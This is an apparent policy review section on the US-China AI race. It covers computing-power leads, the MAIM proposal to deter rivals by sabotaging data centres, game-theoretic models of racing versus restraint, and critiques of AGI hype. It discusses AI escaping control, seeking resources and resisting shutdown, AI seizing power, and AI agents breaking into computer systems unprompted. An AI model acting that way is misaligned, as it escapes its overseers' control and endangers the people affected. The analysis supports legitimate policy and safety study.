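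Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the American lead in research is only a few months but the lead in computing power is worth years. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, but this might make its research only 1.9 times as fast because researchers cannot do everything in parallel. If these figures are right, American companies could move some of their computing power to safety work and still keep up with China.

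Computing power also determines how many AI systems a country can run. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and puts half into research. The United States, with nine units, could spend the same amount on research and have 8.5 units left for its economy and armed forces, 17 times as much as China.

Parrack adds that hurrying does not always save time. OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these. A sprint would not secure the lead if China could steal the results, so the time gained by slowing down could also go into protecting the laboratories from spies.

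These arguments address the contest for superintelligence better than Leavy's point about open-weight models, because having more chips does not make an American model free to download. But Amodei's proposals cover only the most advanced models, so companies could still release weaker ones openly. Parrack's case also depends on export controls continuing to work. He considers the possibility of China combining its chips in one project while American companies keep theirs separate, which would shrink any single American laboratory's advantage.

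Bauschard criticizes the plan because he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. The best model might be American one month and Chinese the next. He would take a lead seriously if, for example, China could attack American infrastructure with AI and American systems could neither stop the attack nor recover from it. The drones Amodei warns about are a more specific threat than a leaderboard ranking, but they too require much more than a good model.

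Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay, which describes AI as likely to escape human control when discussing safety but as an obedient weapon when discussing China. This is not quite fair, because Amodei mentions both possibilities for Chinese projects. Shultz's criticism of the same passage is harder to answer: Amodei says that American companies are "carefully preventing" loss of control, although their recent incidents are among his reasons for slowing down.

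The AI Futures Project shares Amodei's wish to slow down but thinks his plan would provide far too little time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping on safety research. An American lead of a few months is too short for that, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. Amodei's own figures support the same conclusion. If making AI safe takes even one extra year and the lead is shorter than that, American companies can get the remaining time only by slowing China down or persuading it to slow down too.

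Amodei would hold back a model if its safety had not kept up with its capabilities, but researchers cannot yet measure the risk well, so officials would face disputed judgements about each model. Lifland would instead cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors could check such a cap without deciding whether a particular model was dangerous. A company that found a more efficient method could still advance quickly under the cap, so regulators might have to keep lowering it.

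### Deterrence by sabotage

A large American lead could itself be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort before it was too late. The second position starts from this fear. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of sabotage to maintain stability.

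Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, and Eric Schmidt had chaired the commission that warned in 2021 of China's progress. Alexandr Wang had told Trump in a newspaper advertisement six weeks before their paper appeared that America must win the AI war. They argue that a state has good reason to disable a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeds, because success could threaten the state's survival whether or not the rival can control the system. The rival may lose control of a system that then threatens everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate everyone else.

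Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotaging a rival's AI project would be fairly easy, because advanced AI depends on large data centres that need constant power and cooling. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to try to dominate others through AI. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. They believe MAIM already describes the position of the United States and China. They expect a Manhattan Project for superintelligence to end in "extreme escalation", because a rival would see it as a bid for dominance.

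A state could respond to such a project in stages, which they call an escalation ladder:

1. It spies on the project to find out how far it has got.
2. It secretly sabotages the work, for example by having hackers or insiders spoil a training run.
3. It openly attacks the data centres, or their power and cooling, with cyberweapons.
4. It attacks the data centres physically.

A state would normally start with the mildest measures and escalate only if its rival persisted. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make the stages of escalation clear in advance, so that neither side mistakes a limited attack on a data centre for the start of a general war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and using inspections to show that projects are harmless.

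Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that is usually obvious, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires it to recognise a dangerous AI project and stop it before it is finished. The penalty is also much smaller, since a country can rebuild a data centre but not its destroyed cities. This makes the threat more believable, but also makes states more willing to risk triggering it. Nuclear deterrence is most stable when each side's weapons can survive an attack, while MAIM requires each side's AI projects to remain vulnerable.

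### Whether the threat would keep the peace

Critics doubt that states could see a bid for superintelligence coming. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that computing power is an unreliable guide to progress. Satellites can photograph a data centre but not the discovery of a better training method. A government could therefore miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied later that year that intelligence agencies can judge progress from the inside, by recruiting employees and hacking into a laboratory's communications. Their reply is more convincing for today's large commercial laboratories than for a small secret project.

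Even with good intelligence, a government would still have to decide when to act. AI improves gradually, so there is no distinct event like a missile launch to respond to. Recursive self-improvement is one possible red line, but Amodei's essays show that the term now covers everything from routine coding to fully autonomous self-improvement, which no company has achieved. Companies long ago crossed any line drawn at using AI to improve AI, while a line drawn at full automation might leave a rival only a few weeks to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without exact red lines and that governments can clarify them through talks. Amodei's waiting period, if inspectors could verify it, might give the two countries a more definite line to watch.

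Sabotage might also fail. A laboratory can keep copies of a model in several places, spread its work across many data centres, and restart a spoiled training run from an earlier version. Researchers would remember their methods even if an attack destroyed every machine. Defenders of MAIM can reply that a delay is often enough, and that a state can attack again. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack. A state would then have to choose between accepting its rival's success and risking a war.

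This puts MAIM in conflict with pacing. Amodei and Parrack want American laboratories to keep out Chinese spies and hackers so that China cannot steal the lead. The same defences would make it harder for China to see what the laboratories are doing, or to stop them without using force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves want companies to protect their models from terrorists, and it is hard to build defences that stop terrorists but let a rival government in.

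A state that expects such defences may also be tempted to strike early. Suppose it believes that sabotage has a 90% chance of working this year but only a 40% chance next year, once its rival has moved the project to protected sites. If it waits for proof that the project is dangerous, it gives up more than half of its chance of stopping it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can answer that the threat of superintelligence creates this temptation, not their proposal. Discussing it openly might at least help governments agree on limits. But a government that adopted sabotage as official policy would also prepare for it, and its rival could see those preparations as signs of a coming attack.

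Anton Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, published the following week, questions the proposal's assumption that security agencies will soon take a leading part in AI development. In early 2025 private investors were paying for most of the work, Trump was promoting data centres mainly for their civilian benefits, and China's government seemed to treat its AI companies much like those in other important industries. Leicht fears that confident predictions of military control will help bring it about, and that the resulting secrecy would be hard to reverse.

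By December 2026, some of his evidence was out of date. The US government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and put the country's intelligence chief in charge of coordinating AI policy, but private companies still built the leading models. MAIM requires governments to regard a company's training run as a possible reason for attacking another country, though not to own the laboratories themselves.

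AI agents that break into computer systems without being told to are another danger. If a Chinese laboratory found an American company's agents in its network, it might mistake the accident for the first stage of a sabotage campaign. American officials could use the planned hotline to explain what had happened, but Chinese officials might not believe them.

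## The case that racing to AGI defeats its own purpose

Supporters of pacing and of deterrence want to manage the contest for AGI. Other critics argue that a government that takes AGI seriously as a security matter should stay out of the contest, because a race would make its own country less safe. Their argument rests only on national self-interest, so a government could accept it without caring what happened to its rivals.

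### What the racing view has to assume

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the advice to race:

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while rivals do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend on who holds that advantage.
4. Another state or company is racing to AGI, or is likely to start.

They begin by granting all four, and argue that racing is a mistake anyway.

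Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not dispute that AGI may be near, but they reject the conclusion that racing does little harm. Supporters of racing say that researchers learn how to make AI safe mainly by studying stronger models, so slowing AI would also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models, and so will know less about safety when AI reaches any given level. Much safety research also consists of tests to detect when a model has become too dangerous, which are of little use if the developer can't stop for fear of falling behind.

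They also accept that a hostile state with a decisive advantage would be a grave threat, but deny that preventing this would make a country secure. They list five possible catastrophes: AI takes power against its makers' wishes, its controllers misuse it, a rival starts a war to prevent its completion, rapid disruptions overwhelm society, or competition leads people to hand over control gradually. Technical work on alignment could remove only the first. The rest call for laws, treaties and institutions, which take time and public debate. The dangers also rest on different assumptions, so a sceptic has to answer each one separately. If each independently had a 3% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 14%.

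Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do dispute the second assumption. A country might dominate rivals whose AI was fifteen levels behind its own, but not rivals only one level behind, and rivals could stay close by stealing or copying the leader's models. An intelligence explosion might open a wider gap, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country would have the advantage.

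Against the fourth assumption, they argue that one country's racing gives others a reason to start. They thought no AGI race was under way in 2025, and they deny that anyone can be sure a rival will race whatever happens. But they take no position on what a country should do if it were sure. This leaves a gap in their argument, because many supporters of racing believe they are in that situation.

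Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their case by revising the payoffs of their prisoner's dilemma in stages:

| Outcome for one player | Case for racing | After counting the risks | After doubting the advantage | With cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last change accounts for most of the result. Before it, a player who races never does worse than one who holds back, since both choices earn 3 if the rival holds back, and racing earns 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Someone who thought international cooperation was hopeless would not make the last change, and would race. However, the second column favors the racing view, because it lowers the value of a race between two players but not the value of racing alone, even though a lone racer could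 also lose control of its AI.

### Being overtaken, starting a war, losing control

Rendall and colleagues group the dangers of a race into three categories. The simplest is that the country that starts the race may lose it. At most one country can win, and a developer willing to neglect safety may reach AGI before a careful one. If a rival was not trying hard to reach AGI, provoking it to try harder also puts the country's own lead at risk.

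A race could also lead to war. Leaders who expected to have only minutes to react might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union partly automated that decision with its "dead hand" system, and Rendall and colleagues think the idea would appeal most to weaker states that were losing ground. Because AI capabilities are hard to judge, two countries might also go to war each believing it would win, and one might not know that hackers had already compromised its forces.

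Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a country would attack just to stop a rival's AI project. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so an attack by either on the other's data centres would be extremely dangerous. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and leaders might take a similar risk if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

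Historians and strategists know the first two dangers well from earlier arms races, but the third, loss of control, is new. A warhead has no aims of its own, so a country that wins an ordinary arms race has less to fear than before, whereas the winner of an AGI race could be in danger from the system it built. Rendall and colleagues explain that an AI with almost any goal would be more likely to achieve it if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. It might harm people by using things they need, even if it were not conscious and did not hate them.

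The risk of losing control of AI changes the usual analysis of arms races. In a normal race, building faster may waste money or frighten a rival, but it does not make a country lose control of its weapons. In an AGI race, building faster helps a country win but leaves it less time to learn how to control its AI, so the country could be destroyed even if its rival did nothing. The least cautious developer may also decide the outcome for everyone, because even if nine out of ten capable developers refused to build a dangerous system, the tenth could still build one.

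The risk of losing control of AI also gives each country a reason to make its rivals' AI safer, whereas a government that thought only about relative power would keep safety knowledge to itself. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to share its solutions to AI alignment in the same way, since an uncontrolled Chinese system would threaten Americans too.

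Researchers still disagree about how likely loss of control is. Rendall and colleagues cite the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which 40% saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also quote a 2023 review of the evidence, which concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that such AI was a large threat to human existence or that it was no threat. The 2026 cases of AI agents breaking into computer systems make the danger harder to dismiss, though those agents were far from powerful enough to take over a country.

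Aschenbrenner cited the same danger as a reason to race, arguing that a country with a long lead could pause to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan would require the United States to approach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then persuade or force China to accept its safety rules. The US government would also have to want to use the lead for safety work, and they see little sign that Trump's administration does.

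### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, two beliefs held by people who want to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. They draw three conclusions from these beliefs.

A rival that understood what superintelligence could do would have reason to attack before the project succeeded. They see only three ways for the United States to avoid that risk, and each undermines the case for racing:

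- China has not noticed what superintelligence would mean. But then China is not racing, and the United States has nobody to beat.
- The United States keeps its progress secret. But the project would need huge data centres and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide.
- China thinks it can win. But then the race is close, and the United States has no spare lead to use for safety.

Better security does not solve the problem. China can keep up if it can steal American research, but preventing the theft gives it more reason to use force.

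The same beliefs make loss of control more likely and more serious. If AI improved gradually, other countries would keep pace and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. Such an advantage therefore requires very rapid improvement, which would leave people the least time to develop new methods of control. An AI that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's. Katzke and Futerman share Bengio's worry that the people in charge of such a system could use it to seize power at home, ending the democracy the race was meant to protect.

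These conclusions apply only to people who hold both beliefs. Sacks, who judges the race largely by market share, could ignore them. Katzke and Futerman agree that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence, and they take no position on how likely loss of control is. As evidence that a country might attack, they cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who were behind regularly went to war. This is weak evidence of what governments would do, because players don't have to live with the consequences.

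Katzke and Futerman also explain why a government might race even if it knew the danger. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese domination. If the United States considers these outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. It would hold back if an agreement cut the chance of China building superintelligence to 5%.

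### A worked example

These payoffs are invented only to show how the risk of catastrophe changes a race between two countries. If only one country races and wins, it gets 100 and its rival gets −50. If both hold back, each gets 40. If both race, each gets 25 on average, because either might win. A catastrophe, such as losing control of the AI, lowers each country's payoff by 1,000, and a race is equally likely to cause one whether one country races or both do.

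| What happens | Your payoff with no risk | Your average payoff with a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| You race alone | 100 | −10 |
| Both hold back | 40 | 40 |
| Both race | 25 | −77.5 |
| You hold back alone | −50 | −145 |

With no risk, you should race whatever your rival does, since 100 beats 40 and 25 beats −50. With a 10% risk, racing alone is worth

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −10.

If its rival holds back, a country now does better by holding back too. Mutual restraint is now stable, meaning that neither country can gain by changing its choice alone. But mutual racing is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing (−77.5) than by holding back (−145).

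The switch comes at the risk *p* for which racing alone is worth the same as mutual restraint:

100 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p* = 40, so *p* = 60/1,100, or about 5.5%.

Below that level, each country is tempted to race even if it is certain the other will hold back. Above it, the only reason to race is fear that the other will. Game theorists call this second situation a trust dilemma or stag hunt. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the popular claim that "they" will build AGI if "we" don't assumes a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, one country might build AGI only because it expects the other to.

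The higher the risk, the less trust is required. In this example, at a 6% risk you should hold back only if you are at least 92% sure that your rival will too. At 10% you need to be about 57% sure, and at 20% only 27%. Katzke and Futerman make the same point in general terms, and conclude that inspections could prevent a race even if they were far from perfect.

The paper's conclusion is too optimistic given its own assumption that a state considers falling under a rival's complete control as bad as any other disaster, including human extinction. If the loss from holding back alone is 1,000 instead of 50, mutual restraint is still stable at a 10% risk, but each state now needs to be about 95% sure that its rival will hold back too, so governments that fear domination more need better inspections.

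### Does one country's restraint reduce the danger?

The example assumes that a second racer adds no risk. If a second racer does add risk, restraint becomes more attractive. Suppose one racer creates a 10% risk and two create a 20% risk. Joining your rival's race would then be worth −180, while holding back would still be worth −145, so holding back is the better choice even if your rival races.

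*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) analyzes a similar choice for developers deciding whether to let AI improve itself. If their risks add up, a moderate risk produces a prisoner's dilemma, and a high risk makes going ahead harmful even to the developer who does it. If the risks do not add up, the same high risk produces a trust dilemma. Whether they add up depends on the source of the danger. Two laboratories that might each lose control of a different system probably create more risk than one. If the main danger is that the first superintelligence escapes, a second project may add little risk, except by making the first one hurry.

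*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result. In its model, the catastrophe would hit everyone, so the harm enters every player's calculations and cancels out. Increasing the harm does not discourage anyone from racing, and a higher risk widens the range of conditions in which players go ahead with a project they expect to do more harm than good. The harm also cancels out in the worked example once your rival is racing, because you face the 10% risk whatever you do, but it does not if mutual restraint removes the risk altogether. Whether a government thinks the size of the danger matters should therefore depend on whether it thinks mutual restraint can be achieved and maintained.

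*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers a leading country and one that is behind, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Its formulas can also be applied to two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to succeed. In that case, each country will hold back if the other does, provided it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. It will hold back against a rival that races only if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least about 8.9 times as bad. Between those figures the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each will hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same. If losing a race that ended safely were still worth 30% as much as winning it, the lower figure would fall to about 0.8.

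In their model, a country that pauses can still win later without any risk of catastrophe. This makes their "moratorium" closer to slow and perfectly safe development than to a ban, and so easier to accept. They also find cases where the leader holds back but the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) points to the same weakness. In its game, acting unsafely earns a player a higher score in every round, although two players who always act safely do better in total once the risk exceeds about 13%.

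RAND researchers have also modelled the problem. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, take account of what countries earn from AI on the way to AGI and when they expect AGI. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds accumulating risks such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. None of these models can show which game the United States and China are playing, because that depends on how dangerous their leaders think AGI is.

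### Low or conflicting estimates of the risk

A government that puts the risk at 1% can accept all this reasoning and still race. In the worked example, racing alone would be worth 89 to it, more than twice as much as mutual restraint. Nobody can reliably prove that the 1% estimate is wrong. Roussel and colleagues draw their 15% figure from surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. Those researchers were giving opinions, and their opinions were about advanced AI in general rather than a race between two states.

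Even a government that is convinced of the danger has to consider what its rival believes. If you put the risk at 10% but your rival puts it at 2%, your rival expects a payoff of 78 from racing alone and will race even if it trusts you completely. You should then race too, even though you think the likely result is terrible. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such differences in belief. They argue that leaders increasingly recognise the danger, but part of their evidence is President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump has since revoked.

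To be trusted, each country must therefore show that it understands the danger and that it is keeping its promises. A government could publish evidence of dangerous behaviour by its own country's AI, which would help a rival reach the same estimate of the danger. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends measures that do not depend on a rival's beliefs. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against AI-enabled forces, whether AI progress turns out to be fast or slow.

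### Kreps's case for moving faster

Another reply is that going slowly is itself dangerous. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about this in separate chapters of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. They may assume the worst and act on it. Faster development would shorten that period, provided that countries could see enough of one another's progress.

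Kreps also thinks AGI could make crises less dangerous once it arrives. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, and might learn that a move they consider defensive would look to the rival like preparation for an attack. If both sides' systems gave similar forecasts, their leaders would be less likely to misread each other. Governments and companies would build their own systems and agree on common ways to test them and present the results. She does not expect the United Nations to run one.

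Her argument depends on countries publishing test results or revealing how much computing power they are using, and she concedes that a country that did so could be at a disadvantage if its rival did not. She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If it is only a few years away, a faster race would remove much less uncertainty, and the lost time for safety research would matter more.

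Her historical example also partly supports the opposite conclusion. She cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other, but these all happened after the atomic bomb was built. Finishing the weapon quickly did not end the uncertainty, because each side still had to guess how many weapons the other had and when it would use them.

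Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, takes the opposing view in his chapter. He argues that competition makes developers cut corners, and that they were already doing so in 2025. In 2023, companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers only days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also written policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Racing companies also have reason to hide their methods, so a faster race may destroy the openness that Kreps's argument depends on.

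## The case that AGI claims mislead policy and serve the industry

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose a race to AGI, but they take the prospect of AGI seriously. Other critics ask why governments have built so much policy around AGI in the first place. They see talk of AGI, and of a race to build it, as a political tool that benefits the people who use it. They make three charges:

- *Vagueness:* AGI has no agreed meaning, so governments cannot base sound policy on it.
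- *Profit:* Claims about AGI and a race with China bring AI companies investment, contracts and lighter rules.
- *Distraction:* Attention to a future AGI draws governments away from the harms AI causes now and from ordinary ways of governing it.

Each charge could be right even if the others are wrong. A forecaster can profit from an accurate forecast, and a vague forecast can mislead a government even if the forecaster gains nothing from it.

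### A goal without a definition

*Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) shows how the meaning of AGI can shift within a single conversation. In March 2025 the journalist Ezra Klein interviewed Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI. They first described AGI as a system that could do anything a person can do at a computer, "but better", then as "extraordinarily capable A.I. systems", and finally as systems that can replace people in mentally demanding jobs. Salvaggio objects that the last definition would cover calculators and automatic telephone switchboards.

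Some definitions of AGI are financial. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, has suggested that AGI is a system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) reports that Microsoft and OpenAI set the test at $100 billion in profit in a leaked agreement. The profit test does not measure what a system can do, since a company could pass it by selling a system that cannot do most jobs, or fail it by giving a true AGI away.

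The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", meaning that a goal so abstract and absolute takes priority over every other goal. Its example is Eric Schmidt, who dismissed concerns about data centres' energy use by saying that people were not organised to solve climate change anyway, so it was better to build the data centres and let AI solve it. If the expected benefit of AGI is unlimited, no finite harm can outweigh it. Unlike promoters of earlier technical fixes, AGI's promoters do not have to explain how their product would solve the problem.

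Fear of a rival can have the same effect. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI. AI Now describes the programme as a failure even by its own standards.

The political scientist Jon Lindsay argues in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) that accounts of AGI support any conclusion because they contradict themselves. He appeals to the principle of explosion, a rule of classical logic under which a contradiction proves anything. Lindsay finds such contradictions in Henry Kissinger's last book, written with Schmidt and others, which predicts that AI will both bring order to the world and destabilise it. But some of the passages he quotes are not contradictory, because they describe alternative outcomes, such as losing control of AI or submitting to whoever wins.

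The objection that AGI is a vague term most weakens policies that have AGI itself as their goal, such as the Review Commission's proposed Manhattan Project. Congress could fund such a programme for years without being able to tell whether it had succeeded. The objection matters much less for policies with measurable limits, such as the 2022 export controls, which restricted chips above stated speeds and which officials could enforce without deciding what AGI means.

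### How an uncertain future attracts money and authority

Vagueness may help the people who promote AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguishes ordinary hype, which fades when a product disappoints, from "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time. Because nobody can check such a promise now, it can attract money and attention for much longer. He finds nine kinds of uncertainty in statements by AGI's promoters. Four concern what AGI is, what it would be used for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

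His account of how these uncertainties produce money and power has four main steps:

1. A broad promise appeals to many people at once. An investor can imagine enormous profits, a scientist new cures and a general a decisive weapon.
2. Promoters describe AGI as close enough to require action now but set no firm deadline, so they create urgency without risking a clear failure.
3. Investors and governments pay for research and data centres. These are real, and they make the promised future look more credible.
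4. Officials turn to the promoters for advice about that future, which gives private companies influence over the rules that will govern them.

Investors may keep funding a company even if they think it will probably fail to build AGI. Suppose an investor thinks a company has a 2% chance of building AGI and becoming worth 100 times as much, and will otherwise be worthless. The expected return is twice the investment (0.02 × 100 = 2). Several years without AGI would not prove the 2% estimate wrong, so this reasoning is hard to check. But it is not irrational, and governments reason the same way when they prepare for an unlikely war.

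Belsunces Gonçalves points to the funding round of up to $40 billion that OpenAI announced in April 2025, then the largest ever for a private technology company. But he studied what promoters said and wrote, not how investors decided. OpenAI already had hundreds of millions of users, and investors may have been paying for that business as well as for the hope of AGI. Some promoters have also given dates, such as Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who said in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. One missed date would not refute a 50% forecast, but if a forecaster made many such predictions, others could check how accurate they were overall.

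Belsunces Gonçalves and AI Now think warnings of disaster help sell AI. A company that describes its product as dangerous also implies that the product is powerful, and presents itself as the responsible party to build it. AI Now adds that such warnings strengthen the case for keeping AI from China, and reduce a wide debate about AI to whether it should be developed faster or slower.

### What companies asked for in 2025

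The clearest evidence about profit comes from what companies asked the government to do. Before publishing its AI Action Plan in July 2025, the Trump administration invited comments from the public. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, analysed the responses of several large companies:

| Company | How it described the stakes | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" | A voluntary partnership with the federal government, and relief from a "patchwork" of rules |
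| Google | Policy will decide a "global AI competition" | A federal law overriding state laws on frontier models |
| Anthropic | The United States should strengthen its dominance as China advances | Fewer barriers to rapid deployment, more energy, and government capacity to assess powerful models |
| Amazon | Economic and national security are at stake | Policies that favour "technological dynamism and open markets" |

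OpenAI argued that state rules could "undermine" national security. Anthropic warned that an energy shortage might force American developers to move abroad, where authoritarian governments were already courting them. But Anthropic also asked the government to assess models, which is evidence against the view that the industry only wanted to be left alone.

The companies got some of what they wanted. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Hanna and Bender think promises of AGI helped to motivate the ban, which did not become law. Trump issued an order against state AI laws in December 2025, but it stopped short of overriding them, which Google had proposed. The timing is consistent with successful lobbying but does not prove it, because Trump and many members of Congress already favoured light regulation.

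Technology companies used the same argument before AGI became a common topic in Washington. In notes he prepared for a 2018 Senate hearing, Mark Zuckerberg called American technology companies a "key asset for America" and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Abiri also notes that Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to use AI for weapons, and in February 2025 said that democracies should lead a global competition in AI.

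In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In AI Now Institute's *The A.I. Cold War*, Heidy Khlaaf says companies use the race with China to win "government favors", promote industrial policy that helps them and avoid scrutiny of military AI. The contracts were small by the industry's standards, since $200 million is 0.5% of the $40 billion that OpenAI set out to raise that April. Investment and lighter rules were probably worth far more. Anthropic later put its defence business at risk by insisting on limits to how the Pentagon used Claude, so the wish for contracts does not explain everything the companies did.

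### Abiri's case that deregulation weakens security

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes supporters' claim that lighter rules would make a country safer, and his case does not rest on the companies' motives. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that this belief depends on three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that a lead in AI lasts, that rules slow companies enough to matter, and that being first adds more to security than hasty deployment takes away.

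He argues that AI spreads too quickly for a lead to last. Companies publish models, employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and costs fall. The price of running a model of a given ability dropped about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. On a website where users compare chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% to 1.7% between January 2024 and February 2025. A country that drops its rules would therefore accept lasting risks for a temporary gain. These figures are old, and users' opinions of chatbots are a poor guide to military power, but even supporters of racing usually measure the American lead in months.

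Abiri's evidence that rules need not slow companies comes mostly from other industries. The American drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress let it charge companies fees and set it deadlines. British financial companies that tested products under a regulator's supervision reached the market 40% sooner than under the usual procedure. These cases show that good regulation can be faster than bad regulation, but not that it is faster than no regulation, which is the comparison that matters to a company resisting its first safety law.

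One of Abiri's examples weakens his claim that the choice between safety and speed is "illusory". To show that China also regulates AI, he notes that a mandatory security review delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by about six months. A similar delay would use up most of an eight-month American lead. He replies that later Chinese models passed the review within weeks once the paperwork was standardized, and he admits that badly designed rules can do serious harm. His evidence is stronger support for designing rules carefully than for his claim.

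The main part of his argument concerns security itself. He divides the dangers into three periods, which he takes from testimony that Amodei gave to the Senate in 2023, and explains how deregulation would worsen each:

1. *Disinformation and cyberattacks, already under way.* AI makes false images, cloned voices and fraudulent messages cheap to produce. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly sent share prices down. Defences include labels that record where an image came from, disclosure of how platforms spread content, and liability for foreseeable harm. Companies bear little of the cost of deception, so few will pay for these defences unless the law makes them.
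2. *Biological weapons, within a few years.* A model could guide an amateur through work that once needed a specialist. Governments can require companies to test models before release and to screen orders for DNA. Without such duties, a company that gains by releasing first has reason to cut its tests short, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.
3. *AGI, later.* Racing leaves less time for safety work, as other critics argue, and developers may be unable to withdraw a system that they fail to control. A rival that steals the model gets its abilities without having to adopt any safeguards.

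In each period, faster development creates a dangerous ability that soon reaches adversaries, while deregulation removes the means of protecting against it. The argument is strongest for rules that keep dangerous abilities from spreading or help a country defend itself. It gives much less support to other rules, such as those on copyright, though they may be desirable for other reasons. American law also cannot stop a foreign attacker from using a foreign model, so some of the protection Abiri wants would require international agreements. For AGI, he relies partly on *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project that illustrates how a race might go wrong but is not evidence that it would.

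### What AGI talk leaves out

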